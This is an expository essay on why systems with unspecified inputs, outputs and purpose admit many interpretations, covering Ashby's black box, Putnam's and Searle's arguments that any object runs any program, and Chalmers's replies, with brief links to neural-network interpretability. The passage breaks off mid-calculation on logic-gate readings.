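# Arbitrary interpretation of opaque systems: why unspecified inputs, outputs and purpose allow many readings

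## What is missing when a system's inputs, outputs and purpose are unspecified

Interpreting a system means assigning meanings to its states, such as saying that a voltage is a 1, that a burst of nerve activity stands for a face, or that a program is trying to win a game. For most machines, somebody has already decided which states count as inputs and outputs and what the machine is for, so the assignment goes unnoticed. When nobody has decided these things, many readings fit the same object, and some philosophers have argued that nearly any reading fits nearly any object. The dispute developed in the philosophy of mind, where it calls into question the idea that a brain thinks by running a program. It has since become a practical concern for people who study artificial neural networks, because they can look up every number inside a network and still not know what the numbers mean.

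In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby imagined a sealed box that has just fallen from a flying saucer. An experimenter may prod it, shine a light on it, photograph it or take its temperature, but may not open it. In an easier version familiar to electrical engineers, the box has input and output terminals, so whoever fitted them has already chosen the inputs and outputs. The box from the saucer has no terminals, and there are indefinitely many ways to act on any real object and for it to affect an observer. The experimenter therefore has to choose a set of inputs and a set of outputs, "if only arbitrarily and provisionally", before an orderly investigation can start.

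Ashby gave an example of the notes an experimenter might take on a black box. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing, and the box hums steadily at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch marked K, and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 he accidentally pushes a button marked "!", and the box warms up by 20 °C. These notes already reflect choices about what counts as an input or an output. The experimenter treats the position of a switch as an input but ignores the daylight on the casing. He treats both pitch and temperature as outputs; if he had brought only a microphone, he might have written "no change" at 11.20. Anything he later concludes about the box must come from re-coding these notes, which are his only evidence.

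The choice of variables is provisional, but not every choice works. Ashby shows why with a pendulum 40 cm long and an observer who records only its angle, every quarter of a second. Released from rest at 30°, it swings to 10° and then to −24°. Released from rest at 10°, it swings to 3°. The observer therefore can't predict the next angle from the present one alone. Adding the mass of the bob to the list of variables doesn't help, but adding the angular velocity gives each state a single successor. A pendulum has endless other properties, from its electrical conductivity to the bacteria on its surface, and only certain lists of them would pass this test.

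The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville took a more radical position in *Darkening the Black Box* (2017). He argued that the observer creates the input and the output, and that the test of the resulting pattern is "viability, not truth". The first claim is right about the box from the saucer. The second seems too strong, since the angle-only pendulum failed regardless of anyone's preferences. Glanville does describe the pattern as a product of observer and box together, which allows for a contribution from the box, and the pendulum suggests that this contribution can be large.

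### Sites, coding, range and purpose

An *input-output specification* states which states of a system are inputs, which are outputs, how both are coded, and over what range the behaviour is fixed. Choosing switch K as the input and the pitch of the hum as the output leaves the coding and the range unspecified. A pitch of 240 cycles per second may stand for 0 and 480 for 1, or the reverse, or perhaps the two notes are an octave apart because the box is a musical instrument.

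The range is a separate gap, and a small worked example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* brings it out. A box has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. The experimenter logs seventeen successive moments and then tabulates which output followed which, under each input:

| Input | after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
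| β | h | (no observation) | h | f |

Repeated observations in the log agree, so the box behaves like a machine. But nobody applied β while the box was showing g, and it is now too late to do so because no entry in the table leads back to g. Any of the four letters could go in the empty cell, so four different machines fit the log, even though it contains no errors. To fill the cell, the experimenter needs either a third input that returns the box to g or a second box of the same kind, much as a psychologist who has taught one rat a maze needs a new rat to repeat the experiment.

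Even a full table would not show what the box is for. It might be an alarm, or a piece broken off something larger. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing's purpose comes from its maker's intentions, its history or its present use, but on any of these views the table does not contain it.

### A stone, a calculator, a language model and a neuron

A stone has no specification, even though anyone with a textbook can work out how fast it will fall or cool, including under conditions that nobody has tried. Nobody has a reason to count the sunlight on its upper face as an input and its temperature as an output, rather than any other pair of its properties. No code assigns meanings to the values of either, and the stone has no purpose until someone uses it for something, such as propping a door open.

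Much more remains specified in a pocket calculator whose keys have lost their symbols and whose display lights up in unfamiliar shapes. The keys are still recognizable as inputs and the display as the output, and the maker could say what the device is for. But the coding is lost, so a user can't tell which numbers or operations the keys and shapes stand for. The range has to be extrapolated, as it did when the symbols were intact, because an eight-digit calculator can add 10<sup>16</sup> pairs of numbers, and a person trying one pair a second would need some 300 million years to test them all.

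The other two cases need some vocabulary. A neural network is a long calculation in which numbers pass through successive layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a fixed function $\varphi$:

$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights, and $b$ is one more stored number. The result $a$ is the neuron's *activation*, which neurons in the next layer take in as one of their $x$'s. The activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. *Training* sets the weights, which nobody writes by hand. A procedure called gradient descent repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce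 the error. Neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Its sites are clear, and a fixed list pairs every token with a number, so its token code is clear too. Anyone who has the file can read all the weights, compute the output for any prompt, and start afresh as often as they like, so there are no lost states like g. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>94</sup> different prompts of twenty tokens, and testers see only a tiny fraction of them. The purpose is also only partly specified. The aim of the first stage of training is to predict text, and developers may add that they want a helpful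 assistant. Neither aim specifies what the model should do in a case nobody anticipated.

Even what counts as the output can vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, which outputs a list of probabilities, from the *system* a developer builds around it, which picks the words and may also use tools. An investigator can study either one, as long as she specifies which.

The numerical inputs and output of a single neuron in the middle of that model are recorded, and the formula gives its activation for any set of inputs, including untried ones. But nobody has stated what an activation of 3.2 stands for, or what job the neuron does, if it does one. Training adjusted its weights to lower the whole network's error. A single neuron may also be the wrong thing to ask about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the word *features* for the variables that matter in a network's computation, and hold that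 these are generally not single neurons. If so, a neuron's activation may be like the pendulum's angle, which is easy to measure but no use without the other variables.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what such numbers mean and how the network gets from input to output. Those in the mechanistic branch look for the causal steps inside the network, and do not accept "this part is there in order to do X" in place of those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the researchers' position using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the physical or numerical implementation. Researchers have almost complete access to the implementation and want to find the goal and the algorithm.

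### Decoding rules

An *interpretation* is a claim about what a system computes, represents or aims at, made by assigning meanings to its physical or numerical states. The *decoding rule* assigns a meaning to each state. "A pitch of 480 means yes" is one entry in such a rule. Every interpretation uses a decoding rule, even if nobody has written it down.

A decoding rule leaves the interpreter less freedom when it has to preserve more of the system's internal structure. Ashby compares two ways of relabelling a system with nine states. Someone who treats the states as nine unrelated items can assign the nine labels in any order, which gives 362,880 possibilities. If the states instead come from two dials with three positions each, and the new labels have to keep the dials separate, only 36 possibilities remain, because relabelling one position of one dial changes three states together.

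Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, require more of an interpretation of a neural network than a rule that happens to fit. On their account, a pattern of activations represents a property only if it meets three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that performance drops when researchers remove it. Misrepresentation must also be possible. If researchers copy the pattern from an input that has the property into the processing of one that lacks it, the network should become more likely to treat the second input as having the property. This last condition also matters for other systems, because it is hard to see what someone claims by interpreting a system if nothing could count as the system getting it wrong.

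### Four reasons why more than one reading may fit

*Plurality* is the harmless case. A radio can have one diagram of its electrical connections and another of its mechanical ones. An insulator connects two parts on the mechanical diagram but separates them on the electrical one. Both diagrams are true, so nobody has to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this sort of plurality when they grant that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it. But they insist that the network has internal structure, which an explanation can describe correctly or incorrectly.

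*Underdetermination* means that the available evidence fits several incompatible claims, at most one of which is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. She did not buy six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination. The total isn't enough to tell which, but the receipt would be. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, by the philosopher Kyle Stanford, uses the term "contrastive underdetermination" when rival scientific theories fit the same body of evidence equally well. The empty cell in the table above is an example. Another is a sealed box that conducts current only when two relays are both on, because indefinitely many wiring layouts would behave that way and the box contains only one of them.

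With *indeterminacy* there is no fact to find. Suppose the builders of the box from the saucer meant the higher note as "yes". Even if nobody ever learns this, there is a fact about what they meant, so this is only underdetermination. If an identical box had formed by chance, the experimenter's notes would be the same, but there might be no fact about whether the higher note means "yes". A philosopher who ties meaning to what a thing does, rather than to what anyone intended, would still look for such a fact in the box's behaviour. So people often disagree about whether a case is indeterminate or just hard.

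*Arbitrariness* concerns where a reading's content comes from. Suppose a stone's temperature at noon on five days is 14, 17, 15, 19 and 16 °C. An interpreter writes a rule that 14 means 2, 17 means 3, 15 means 5, 19 means 7 and 16 means 11, then says that the stone has listed the first five prime numbers. The interpreter supplied the primes, and could have done the same with any five different temperatures from a brick by writing a new rule. Because the rule was written to fit the first five temperatures, it doesn't give the next prime, 13, on the sixth day. If the stone is at 18 °C, the rule has no entry, and if it is back at 14 °C, the rule gives 2.

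Arbitrariness and indeterminacy can each occur without the other. Somebody could apply a made-up rule of this kind to the blank calculator, and the reading would be arbitrary because the rule ignores the fact about how the calculator's coding works. With the chance-built box, there may be no fact about whether the higher note is a 1 or a 0, but both codings follow every change in pitch, so most of the information in either reading comes from the box.

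### One program in many materials

Philosophers have long known a respectable way in which descriptions and physical systems fail to match one to one. *Multiple realisation* means that different materials can run the same program or have the same organisation. Ashby's example is a pair of machines. In one, an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring, and the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. The other is an electrical circuit with an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. With the parts suitably matched, both obey the equation

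$$a\frac{d^2z}{dt^2} + b\frac{dz}{dt} + cz = w$$

where $w$ is the input and $z$ the output. The coefficient $a$ is the wheel's inertia in one machine and the inductance in the other, $b$ is friction or resistance, and $c$ is the stiffness of the spring or the reciprocal of the capacitance. Start both from rest, give them the same inputs for as long as you like, and the dials read the same. Cover up the middles and no such test will tell them apart, at least within the range where the match holds (a real spring eventually breaks).

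Reading many programs into one system is the reverse of multiple realisation, in which many systems run one program. The two are easy to confuse because both involve pairing up states. When a wheel and a circuit run the same program, an engineer can write down a single pairing beforehand, and it holds for inputs that nobody has tried. Someone who reads a stone first as playing chess and then as running a payroll needs a new pairing each time, and each pairing only has to match what the stone happened to do. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for both ideas. In the 1960s he used multiple realisation to argue that pain cannot be one particular state of the nervous system, since animals with very different nervous systems feel it. In 1988 he argued that any physical object can be read as running any program.

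## The argument that any physical system can be read as running any program

Putnam's proof appears in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He aimed it at functionalism, a theory of mind he had helped to found. Functionalists hold that being in a mental state, such as pain, is a matter of having the right organisation of causes and effects, whatever the material. In the computational version of the theory, that organisation is a program. But if a stone runs every program, it also runs whichever program functionalists think sufficient for a mind. So either stones have minds or running the program is not enough to have one. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the foundation of a theory of mind.

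The programs in the proof are *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. Putnam began with automata that have no inputs, so the table has one entry for each state. For example, state A might lead to state B, and B back to A.

### How a stone runs ABABABA

Putnam never spelled out what it takes for a physical system to run an automaton, but Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs a definition from the way the proof goes. With that definition filled in, the argument has four premises:

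1. *Non-repetition.* No ordinary physical system is ever in exactly the same total state at two different times.
2. *Free grouping.* Any collection of physical states, however miscellaneous, can count as a single state of the system.
3. *Matching.* A system runs an automaton during a period if some decoding rule pairs its physical states with the automaton's states so that, throughout that period, each state causes one that the table requires next.
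4. *Causation.* Each stage in the history of an ordinary physical system causes the next stage.

Let s1 be the set of all the exact physical states that a stone passes through in the first minute after 12:00, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. To have the stone run the automaton that alternates between A and B, Putnam defined A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6". The stone then goes through ABABABA from 12:00 to 12:07, as the automaton does.

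Nothing about the stone favoured that automaton. Here are the same seven minutes under two other rules:

| Minute starting | Physical state | A→B, B→A | A→B, B→C, C→A | A→B, B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | A | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | B | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | C | B |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | A | B |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | B | B |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | C | B |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | A | B |

The automaton can't produce every string of letters, because each state has only one successor. For example, AAB is impossible because A would have to be followed by both A and B. Ignoring the choice of letters, automata of this kind can produce only 22 different patterns in seven steps. An interpreter can group the stone's states to fit any of them.

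The proof requires non-repetition because a repeated state could receive two different labels. If the stone returned in the third minute to the same state it had been in during the second, that state would belong to both s2 and s3, and the first rule would label it both B and A. A return to a state from the first minute would be consistent with the first rule, which labels both minutes A, but not with the second rule, which requires C in the third minute. Since Putnam wanted a result about every automaton, he had to exclude all such returns.

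Putnam did so by pointing to natural clocks, such as the planets or decaying atoms, whose signals reach every ordinary object. He used the same clocks to support the causation premise. Suppose we know that the stone is in A, so its exact state could lie anywhere in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and we also know the physical conditions at its surface at that moment. Putnam pictured the signals as forming an image of a clock face on the surface and another just inside. If the surface image stood at 12 and the inner one at 11, the electromagnetic and gravitational fields would jump between the two, which he took classical physics to forbid. So the surface conditions determine the interior's exact state. A being with unlimited mathematical ability could then use the laws of physics and the surface conditions at later times to work out that the stone will go into B.

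Chrisley, in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, doubts that signals from clocks carry enough information to keep every ordinary system from repeating a state. Signals from two clocks may cancel out at a point midway between them. And a system that only flips between two states when a signal arrives keeps no record of how many have arrived, so it soon returns to an earlier state. These are fair objections to a claim about every ordinary system, but they give Putnam's opponents little help because, as Chalmers points out, it would still be remarkable if every system that never repeats a state ran every automaton. Two total states differ if a single electron has moved, so presumably a great many stones never repeat one.

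Many readers will be more suspicious of free grouping, since s1, s3, s5 and s7 seem to have nothing in common except the letter Putnam gave them. Chalmers doesn't attack the argument on this point. Excluding "unnatural" groupings would require an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he doesn't think anyone has drawn an adequate one. Engineers also group states, counting many different arrangements of electrons in a memory cell as a 1.

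### Searle's wall and the role of the observer

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the American philosopher Searle (1990) made a similar claim about the wall behind him, but offered no construction comparable to Putnam's. He said the wall was running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs.

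Searle was more interested in the claim that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". By syntax he meant the 0s and 1s that a computer manipulates, considered apart from any meaning. Unlike a carburettor, which has to produce a certain physical effect, a computer could in principle be made out of pigeons trained to peck in the right order, because it only needs something that counts as a 0 and something else that counts as a 1. Searle concluded that physical states count as 0s and 1s only if someone treats them that way. Similarly, he argued, we might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they function as chairs only when someone uses them or regards them as chairs.

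Searle's claim differs from Putnam's theorem. Putnam argued that so many automata fit each object that saying which one it runs tells us nothing about it. A better definition of running an automaton, under which most don't fit, would answer him. Searle thought such a definition was probably available, perhaps one that emphasised causal relations among program states, but that it wouldn't affect his point, because somebody would still have to assign the 0s and 1s even if only one object in the universe fitted a program. He allowed that scientists might find a pattern in his brain that matched the text editor on his computer, but denied that the pattern by itself would be a computation.

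Chrisley replies that whether anyone does interpret an object as running a program depends on the observer, but whether it *could* be interpreted that way, once interpretation is constrained enough, also depends on the object. Many things could pass for a particular 25-state Turing machine (an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape), but vastly more could not, so those that could must have something objective in common. Chalmers agrees, and grants that observers have a choice in a weaker, harmless sense, since one computer can run several programs at once and which of them we mention depends on what we want to know. Searle could still insist that the things that pass for Chrisley's Turing machine share a pattern and not a computation, but that dispute would be largely about what the word "computation" means.

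Another answer to Searle compares computation with motion. A seated train passenger is moving relative to the track and at rest relative to the seat. Nobody infers from this that motion is unreal or that she moves whenever someone chooses to think so. Running a program may likewise be a relation among three things: a physical system, a program and a decoding rule. The stone is objectively in A at 12:02 relative to the first rule in the table. If the letters are swapped, the stone is in B at 12:02, but it still runs the same alternating automaton. Anyone who leaves out the rule must say that the stone is in both A and B at once. Since an automaton can be in only one state at a time, neither the stone nor a desktop computer would then be running any program.

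This reply rejects part of the matching premise, the step from "the system runs the automaton under some rule" to "the system runs the automaton". It denies that the stone runs any automaton independently of a rule. But it doesn't reduce the number of rules, so the stone still runs every automaton relative to some rule, which was Putnam's complaint.

### What the stone would have done otherwise

To reduce the number of rules, one has to say what is wrong with the bad ones. Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, treated this as the problem of telling standard models of a computation from nonstandard ones. Scheutz, in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, describes how Copeland thought one could turn a wall into a nonstandard model. One runs WordStar on a real computer for some number of steps and records what each register (a small store in the processor) contains at each step. One then picks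 a part of the wall to stand for each register and labels its successive states with the entries in the record.

Copeland found three faults with the result. First, all the computing took place in the real computer. Second, the labels were devised afterwards, so they cover only the period of the recording. Third, they support no conclusions about what the wall would have done if the computer's user had pressed a different key. He therefore required an "honest" model to use labels devised beforehand and to make the right counterfactuals true (statements about what the system would have done had its state or input been different). The stone whose temperatures spelled out the first five primes would fail both requirements.

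Scheutz tried to build an honest model that was still absurd. His rule labels the condition of an object's surface during each interval as whatever character the automaton reads at that step, and the state of its interior during the next interval as whatever state the table then requires. He argues that the rule isn't after the fact because he states it in advance and for all inputs. The labels exist only for the string of inputs that occurs, and he takes the requirement about counterfactuals to be "vacuously satisfied". He also doubts that this requirement is fair, because a PC would stop working properly in a strong magnetic field.

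This doesn't seem very convincing. Nobody could use Scheutz's rule to read an input off the object's surface, because applying the rule requires already knowing the input. A defender of the requirement can also restrict it to ordinary conditions, under which the PC would do what its program prescribes for inputs nobody has typed yet. There is no reason to think the wall would do the same.

Chalmers states the requirement more exactly. For every entry P→Q in the automaton's table, it must be true that if the system *were* in a state labelled P, however it got there, it would go into a state labelled Q. Putnam's stone fails this requirement in two ways.

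One failure concerns the transitions that did take place. The stone went from A to B at 12:01, but, as Putnam stressed, it is open to outside influences. If someone had kicked it just after 12:01, it might have entered an unlabelled state outside all seven sets. Putnam's mathematical being could predict the move into B only because Putnam also supplied the conditions at the stone's surface for the following minute. Chalmers regards this as cheating, since the present state is supposed to bring about the next one without information about the future.

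The other failure concerns transitions that never took place. Suppose the automaton also has states C and D, with C leading to D. The stone never entered C on this run, so Putnam's rule assigns no physical states to C, and there is no reason to expect that any we picked would lead to D. Putnam reproduced only one run of the automaton, but an automaton is defined by all its transitions, including those that a particular run doesn't use.

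Putnam anticipated a complaint about counterfactuals. Philosophers often assess a claim such as "if the stone had not been in A, it would not have gone into B" by looking at the possible situations most similar to the actual one, and Putnam thought this kind of similarity was too vague to rely on. Chalmers replies that he needs no such comparison, because he wants A to lead to B in all situations, or nearly all, just as the law of gravity holds for any two masses and not only for some masses between 12:00 and 12:07.

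A harder objection comes from Tim Maudlin, whose argument Chalmers mentions but leaves for separate treatment. If we block a connection in an idle part of a system, some counterfactuals about the system become false, so it no longer runs the same program, even though everything that actually happens in it stays the same. Maudlin thought this couldn't change whether the system is conscious. If he is right, consciousness doesn't depend on running a program. This is a reason to doubt computational theories of consciousness, but it doesn't support the claim that a stone runs WordStar.

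### A clock and a dial

Chalmers goes on to show that a system can easily meet the counterfactual requirement when the automaton has no inputs, which weakens the requirement as an answer to Putnam. The system needs only a clock and a dial. A *clock* is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, whatever happens around it. A *dial* is any part with many possible positions that stays in whichever position it is put.

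Consider an automaton with four states and the table A→B, B→A, C→D, D→A. Suppose that on the actual run the dial is at position 1. Label the successive clock states A, B, A, B and so on. C and D never come up, so assign C to the combination of dial position 2 and the first clock state, and carry on from there according to the table:

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
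| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B | A |

The interpreter defines each state of the automaton as the set of all cells that carry its letter. If the system were in C, with the dial at 2 and the clock in its first state, the clock would advance, the dial would stay at 2, and the system would be in D. Every other entry in the table is satisfied in the same way, including those not used in the actual run. If any of the automaton's states are still missing, the interpreter starts another row. The last column would have no successor, but a clock that never stops avoids this problem.

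Disturbing the system doesn't block the argument either, since the clock by definition keeps going. Chalmers thinks that most physical objects contain a dial, which could be marks on a rock, and that most of them probably contain something like a clock, perhaps in patterns of radioactive decay. So a slightly weaker version of Putnam's theorem still holds under the counterfactual requirement, namely that anything with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that has no inputs.

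Chalmers accepts the result and concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong kind of thing for describing a mind. Each state of such an automaton leads to only one next state, and because the number of states is finite, the path must eventually repeat. There may be several paths, and they may merge, as the two rows above do, but they never branch. A clock is enough to implement one path, and adding a dial allows any number of them. A video recording of a person's life also follows a single path, and nothing in it would respond if events had gone differently.

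One might object that some people have minds even though they can neither sense anything nor move. Chalmers answers by moving the boundary of the system inward, so that stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex counts as the input. Different inputs would then still have produced different states in such a person. The answer depends on where we put the inputs, which is a choice about the input-output specification.

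### Putnam's extension to fixed inputs and outputs

Putnam knew that inputs and outputs would limit his theorem. A stone can't run an automaton that prints characters, because it doesn't print any, and he agreed that interpreters can't call anything they like a printed character. He therefore claimed only that any system with the same inputs and outputs as an automaton also runs that automaton. In his example, an object receives the string 111111 at 12:00 and prints 11 at 12:07. The object passes through a series of internal states during those seven minutes, and an interpreter can group them, as before, to match the states of any automaton that would produce the same output from the same input in the same time.

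This version no longer implies that stones have minds. But it would still be a problem for functionalism, which was meant to improve on behaviourism, the theory that having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways. If behaving the right way is enough to have the right program, the two theories are equivalent.

Chalmers compares two automata. One outputs 0 whatever it receives and does nothing else. The other receives a number, tests exhaustively whether it is prime, and outputs 0 either way. Nobody could tell them apart from their inputs and outputs, but it would be very odd if every simple device that runs the first also ran the second.

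One of Chrisley's two objections is to Putnam's notion of causation, which Putnam took from mathematical physics and openly acknowledged demands little. If events could unfold in only two ways, with Smith either dropping a stone on a glass as his face twitches or doing neither, we could predict the broken glass from the twitch as well as from the dropped stone, and the physicist's equations wouldn't distinguish the two relations. Chrisley argues that a notion that can't separate causes from coincidences isn't a notion of causation. He also describes a computer screen that shows an animated Turing machine. The picture passes through the right states in the right order, but it only depicts a Turing machine, because no image on the screen produces the next one. He therefore rejects the causation premise and argues that Putnam has shown at most that people who see causation everywhere will also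 see computation everywhere.

His other objection is that real computers are embedded in their surroundings. They take signals from keyboards and control screens and printers, and we decide beforehand what counts as an input or an output. If the output is a character on a video display, Chrisley's office wall is ruled out, because changes in the wall don't affect the display. An interpreter could declare afterward that the output was whatever state the wall's surface was in, but he would then have no idea what the next output would be.

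Matching inputs to outputs over a single period is not enough either. Suppose a program that plots a spacecraft's course runs three times, with inputs a, b and c, and gives the answers x, y and z. A lookup table with three entries would give the same answers. On Putnam's view the two are computationally equivalent over that period, but they aren't, because the table has no entry for a fourth input.

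Putnam's modest claim still holds for some systems despite these objections. The causal objection works against his stone but not against a clock, whose states do cause their successors. Chrisley's lookup table fails because it gives the right answers for only three inputs, but Chalmers considers a system that would give the right outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. Even then, an interpreter can read it as running any program consistent with that behaviour, provided the system has a dial and an *input memory*, a part that ends up in a different state after every different sequence of inputs.

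For example, a box that prints 0 in response to every input, and writes each 0 or 1 it receives on a strip of paper, can be read as running an automaton with two internal states, Even and Odd. The automaton also always prints 0, and it switches states whenever it receives a 1. The decoding rule labels the box Even when its strip contains an even number of 1s, and Odd otherwise. If the strip reads 1101, the box is in Odd. A further 1 makes the strip 11011 and puts the box in Even, while a 0 leaves it in Odd, and both results match the automaton. Each input history leaves a different strip, so the rule never has to give one physical state two labels.

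The strip only lists the 1s, so the rule has to count them. Every counterfactual is still true. By the same method, the box runs the primality tester, if we give it a dial for any states that the inputs never reach. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it for automata of this sort. It would follow that two people who behaved the same way in all possible circumstances would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket.

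Nothing the box prints depends on the strip, so one could object that the strip is irrelevant to what the box computes. Chalmers considers requiring causal relevance but isn't sure that it would work. The requirement would also exclude the genuine primality tester that always prints 0, because its calculation doesn't affect the output either.

### Machines whose states have parts

Chalmers traces the trouble to the fact that each state of a finite-state automaton is a single item with no internal structure. He proposes to describe minds and computers instead as *combinatorial-state automata*. The state of such a machine is a list of values, one for each of its parts, and the table specifies how the next value of each part depends on the present values of all of them (and on the input, if there is any). For a machine with ten parts and no input, this is

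$$S'^{\,i} = g_i(S^1, S^2, \dots, S^{10}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 10$$

where $S^i$ is the present value of part $i$, $S'^{\,i}$ is its next value, and $g_i$ is the rule for that part. To run the machine, a physical system must have ten distinct regions, one for each part, and the decoding rule must read the value of each part from its own region.

If each of the ten parts is binary, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations. Each has one required successor, so the system must satisfy 1,024 conditionals of the form "if the parts were in this combination, they would go into that one". A single binary input would double the number to 2,048. In *On Implementing a Computation*, Chalmers considers 1,000 parts with ten values each and gets 10<sup>1000</sup> conditionals, each specifying one of 10<sup>1000</sup> possible successors. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would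 satisfy them all at less than one in (10<sup>1000</sup>) to the power 10<sup>1000</sup>. This estimate treats every possible table of successors as equally likely, which we have no reason to believe of walls, so it is best taken as an illustration.

The difference here is that the interpreter has less freedom to assign labels, as with Ashby's pair of dials. The number of conditionals isn't really responsible, since an ordinary automaton with 1,024 unstructured states and no inputs also has 1,024 transitions, and a clock and a dial would satisfy them all. If each of the ten regions has exactly two physical states, there are 1,024! ways to label the overall states in any order, a number with 2,640 digits, but only 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways to label them region by region. If the interpreter may also choose which region stands for which part, there are about 3.7 billion. Real regions have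 far more than two physical states, which leaves more room in practice, but all the labels still have to work in every combination.

In effect, Chalmers now restricts the free-grouping premise, which he had earlier left unchallenged. An interpreter may still group the states of one part of the system in any way, but may not define that part's value by the state of the whole system.

The paper strip no longer works under these conditions. Suppose a machine has three parts, and we give each a strip that records its own history and the inputs. The first strip's next state then depends only on that strip and the input. But the table will usually require the first part to respond to the second and third, so if we keep the first strip and change the other two, the first part will not change as the table requires. Having every part copy all three strips at every step could fix this, but each strip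 would then triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original length. Chalmers observes that such a system would very soon be larger than the known universe.

Chalmers doesn't claim that the definition is right as it stands. He thinks the exploding system, which is logically possible, satisfies the definition but shouldn't count as running the program. He suggests that the definition might also need to require a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details to others. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite machines of this kind without inputs still have trivial implementations very like the ones they were meant to exclude. If so, a system with parts still needs inputs, and Chalmers's alternative treatment of people cut off from all sensation would be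 in doubt, because it relied on parts alone.

It is also hard to say what counts as a part. The condition that parts occupy distinct regions seems too strict, because ordinary computers violate it. With virtual memory, a computer stores a variable's value wherever there is free space and tracks it with a pointer, so no fixed region belongs to that variable. But if we drop the condition without replacing it, the interpreter can define "part 3 has the value 1" as a long disjunction of states of the whole system. Chalmers shows that any system that runs the corresponding automaton without parts would then also run the one with parts, so the box with the paper strip would again be a problem. He suggests that a weaker kind of independence between parts might be enough, but leaves open how far one can relax the condition.

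## Known inputs and outputs with unknown coding

Most devices allow far fewer interpretations than a stone does. Suppose an engineer finds a component with two input wires and one output wire, and knows which is which. Each wire is either low (0.2–0.7 volts) or high (1.0–1.5 volts). She tries all four combinations of inputs and finds that the output is high only when both inputs are high. The only thing she doesn't know is which voltage range stands for 1 and which for 0.

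| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A device gives a high output when both of its inputs are high, and a low output otherwise. If high means 1, the device computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) uses this device as its main example and traces the idea to Ralph Slutz, an electronic engineer who described a similar case in about 1950.

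### Counting the readings

A function of two binary inputs outputs 0 or 1 for each of four input pairs, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 such functions. Swapping 0 and 1 in both the inputs and the output turns twelve of them into a different function. The other four, called *self-dual*, stay the same. Each copies or negates one of the two inputs. There are only four because flipping both inputs of a self-dual function must flip its output. Its output for 0,0 therefore fixes its output for 1,1, and its output for 0,1 fixes its output for 1,0, which leaves two free binary choices.

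With $n$ inputs, the same reasoning gives $2^{2^{n-1}}$ self-dual functions out of $2^{2^n}$, or one in 16 for three inputs and one in 65,536 for five. Fresco and colleagues use these figures against the suggestion that only small, uninteresting circuits are ambiguous. But the figures give every function equal weight, and neither engineering nor evolution produces functions at random. For example, people deliberately build circuits that take a majority vote among three inputs, and these are self-dual.

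So far the engineer has used one code for all three wires. Real circuits sometimes mix conventions, so suppose she can choose a code for each wire separately, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 decoding rules. In the table above, the last row has a different output from the other three. The two input codes determine which of the four pairs of digits labels that row, and the output code determines whether its output is the only 1 or the only 0. The eight rules therefore give eight different functions, including AND, OR and "input 1 but not input 2".

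For an XOR device, whose output is high when exactly one input is high, the eight rules give only two functions, XOR and its negation. Swapping the code on any one wire, whether input or output, changes "the inputs differ" to "the inputs are the same" or back again.

A more permissive rule labels the two input wires jointly, so that each of the four pairs of voltages can get any of the four pairs of digits. There are 4! = 24 ways to do this, or 48 rules with the choice of output code. The AND device still has eight readings, because separate codes could already put its odd row anywhere. The XOR device has a high output on two rows out of four, and joint labelling can move those rows to any two of the four digit pairs, which gives

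$$\binom{4}{2} = 6$$

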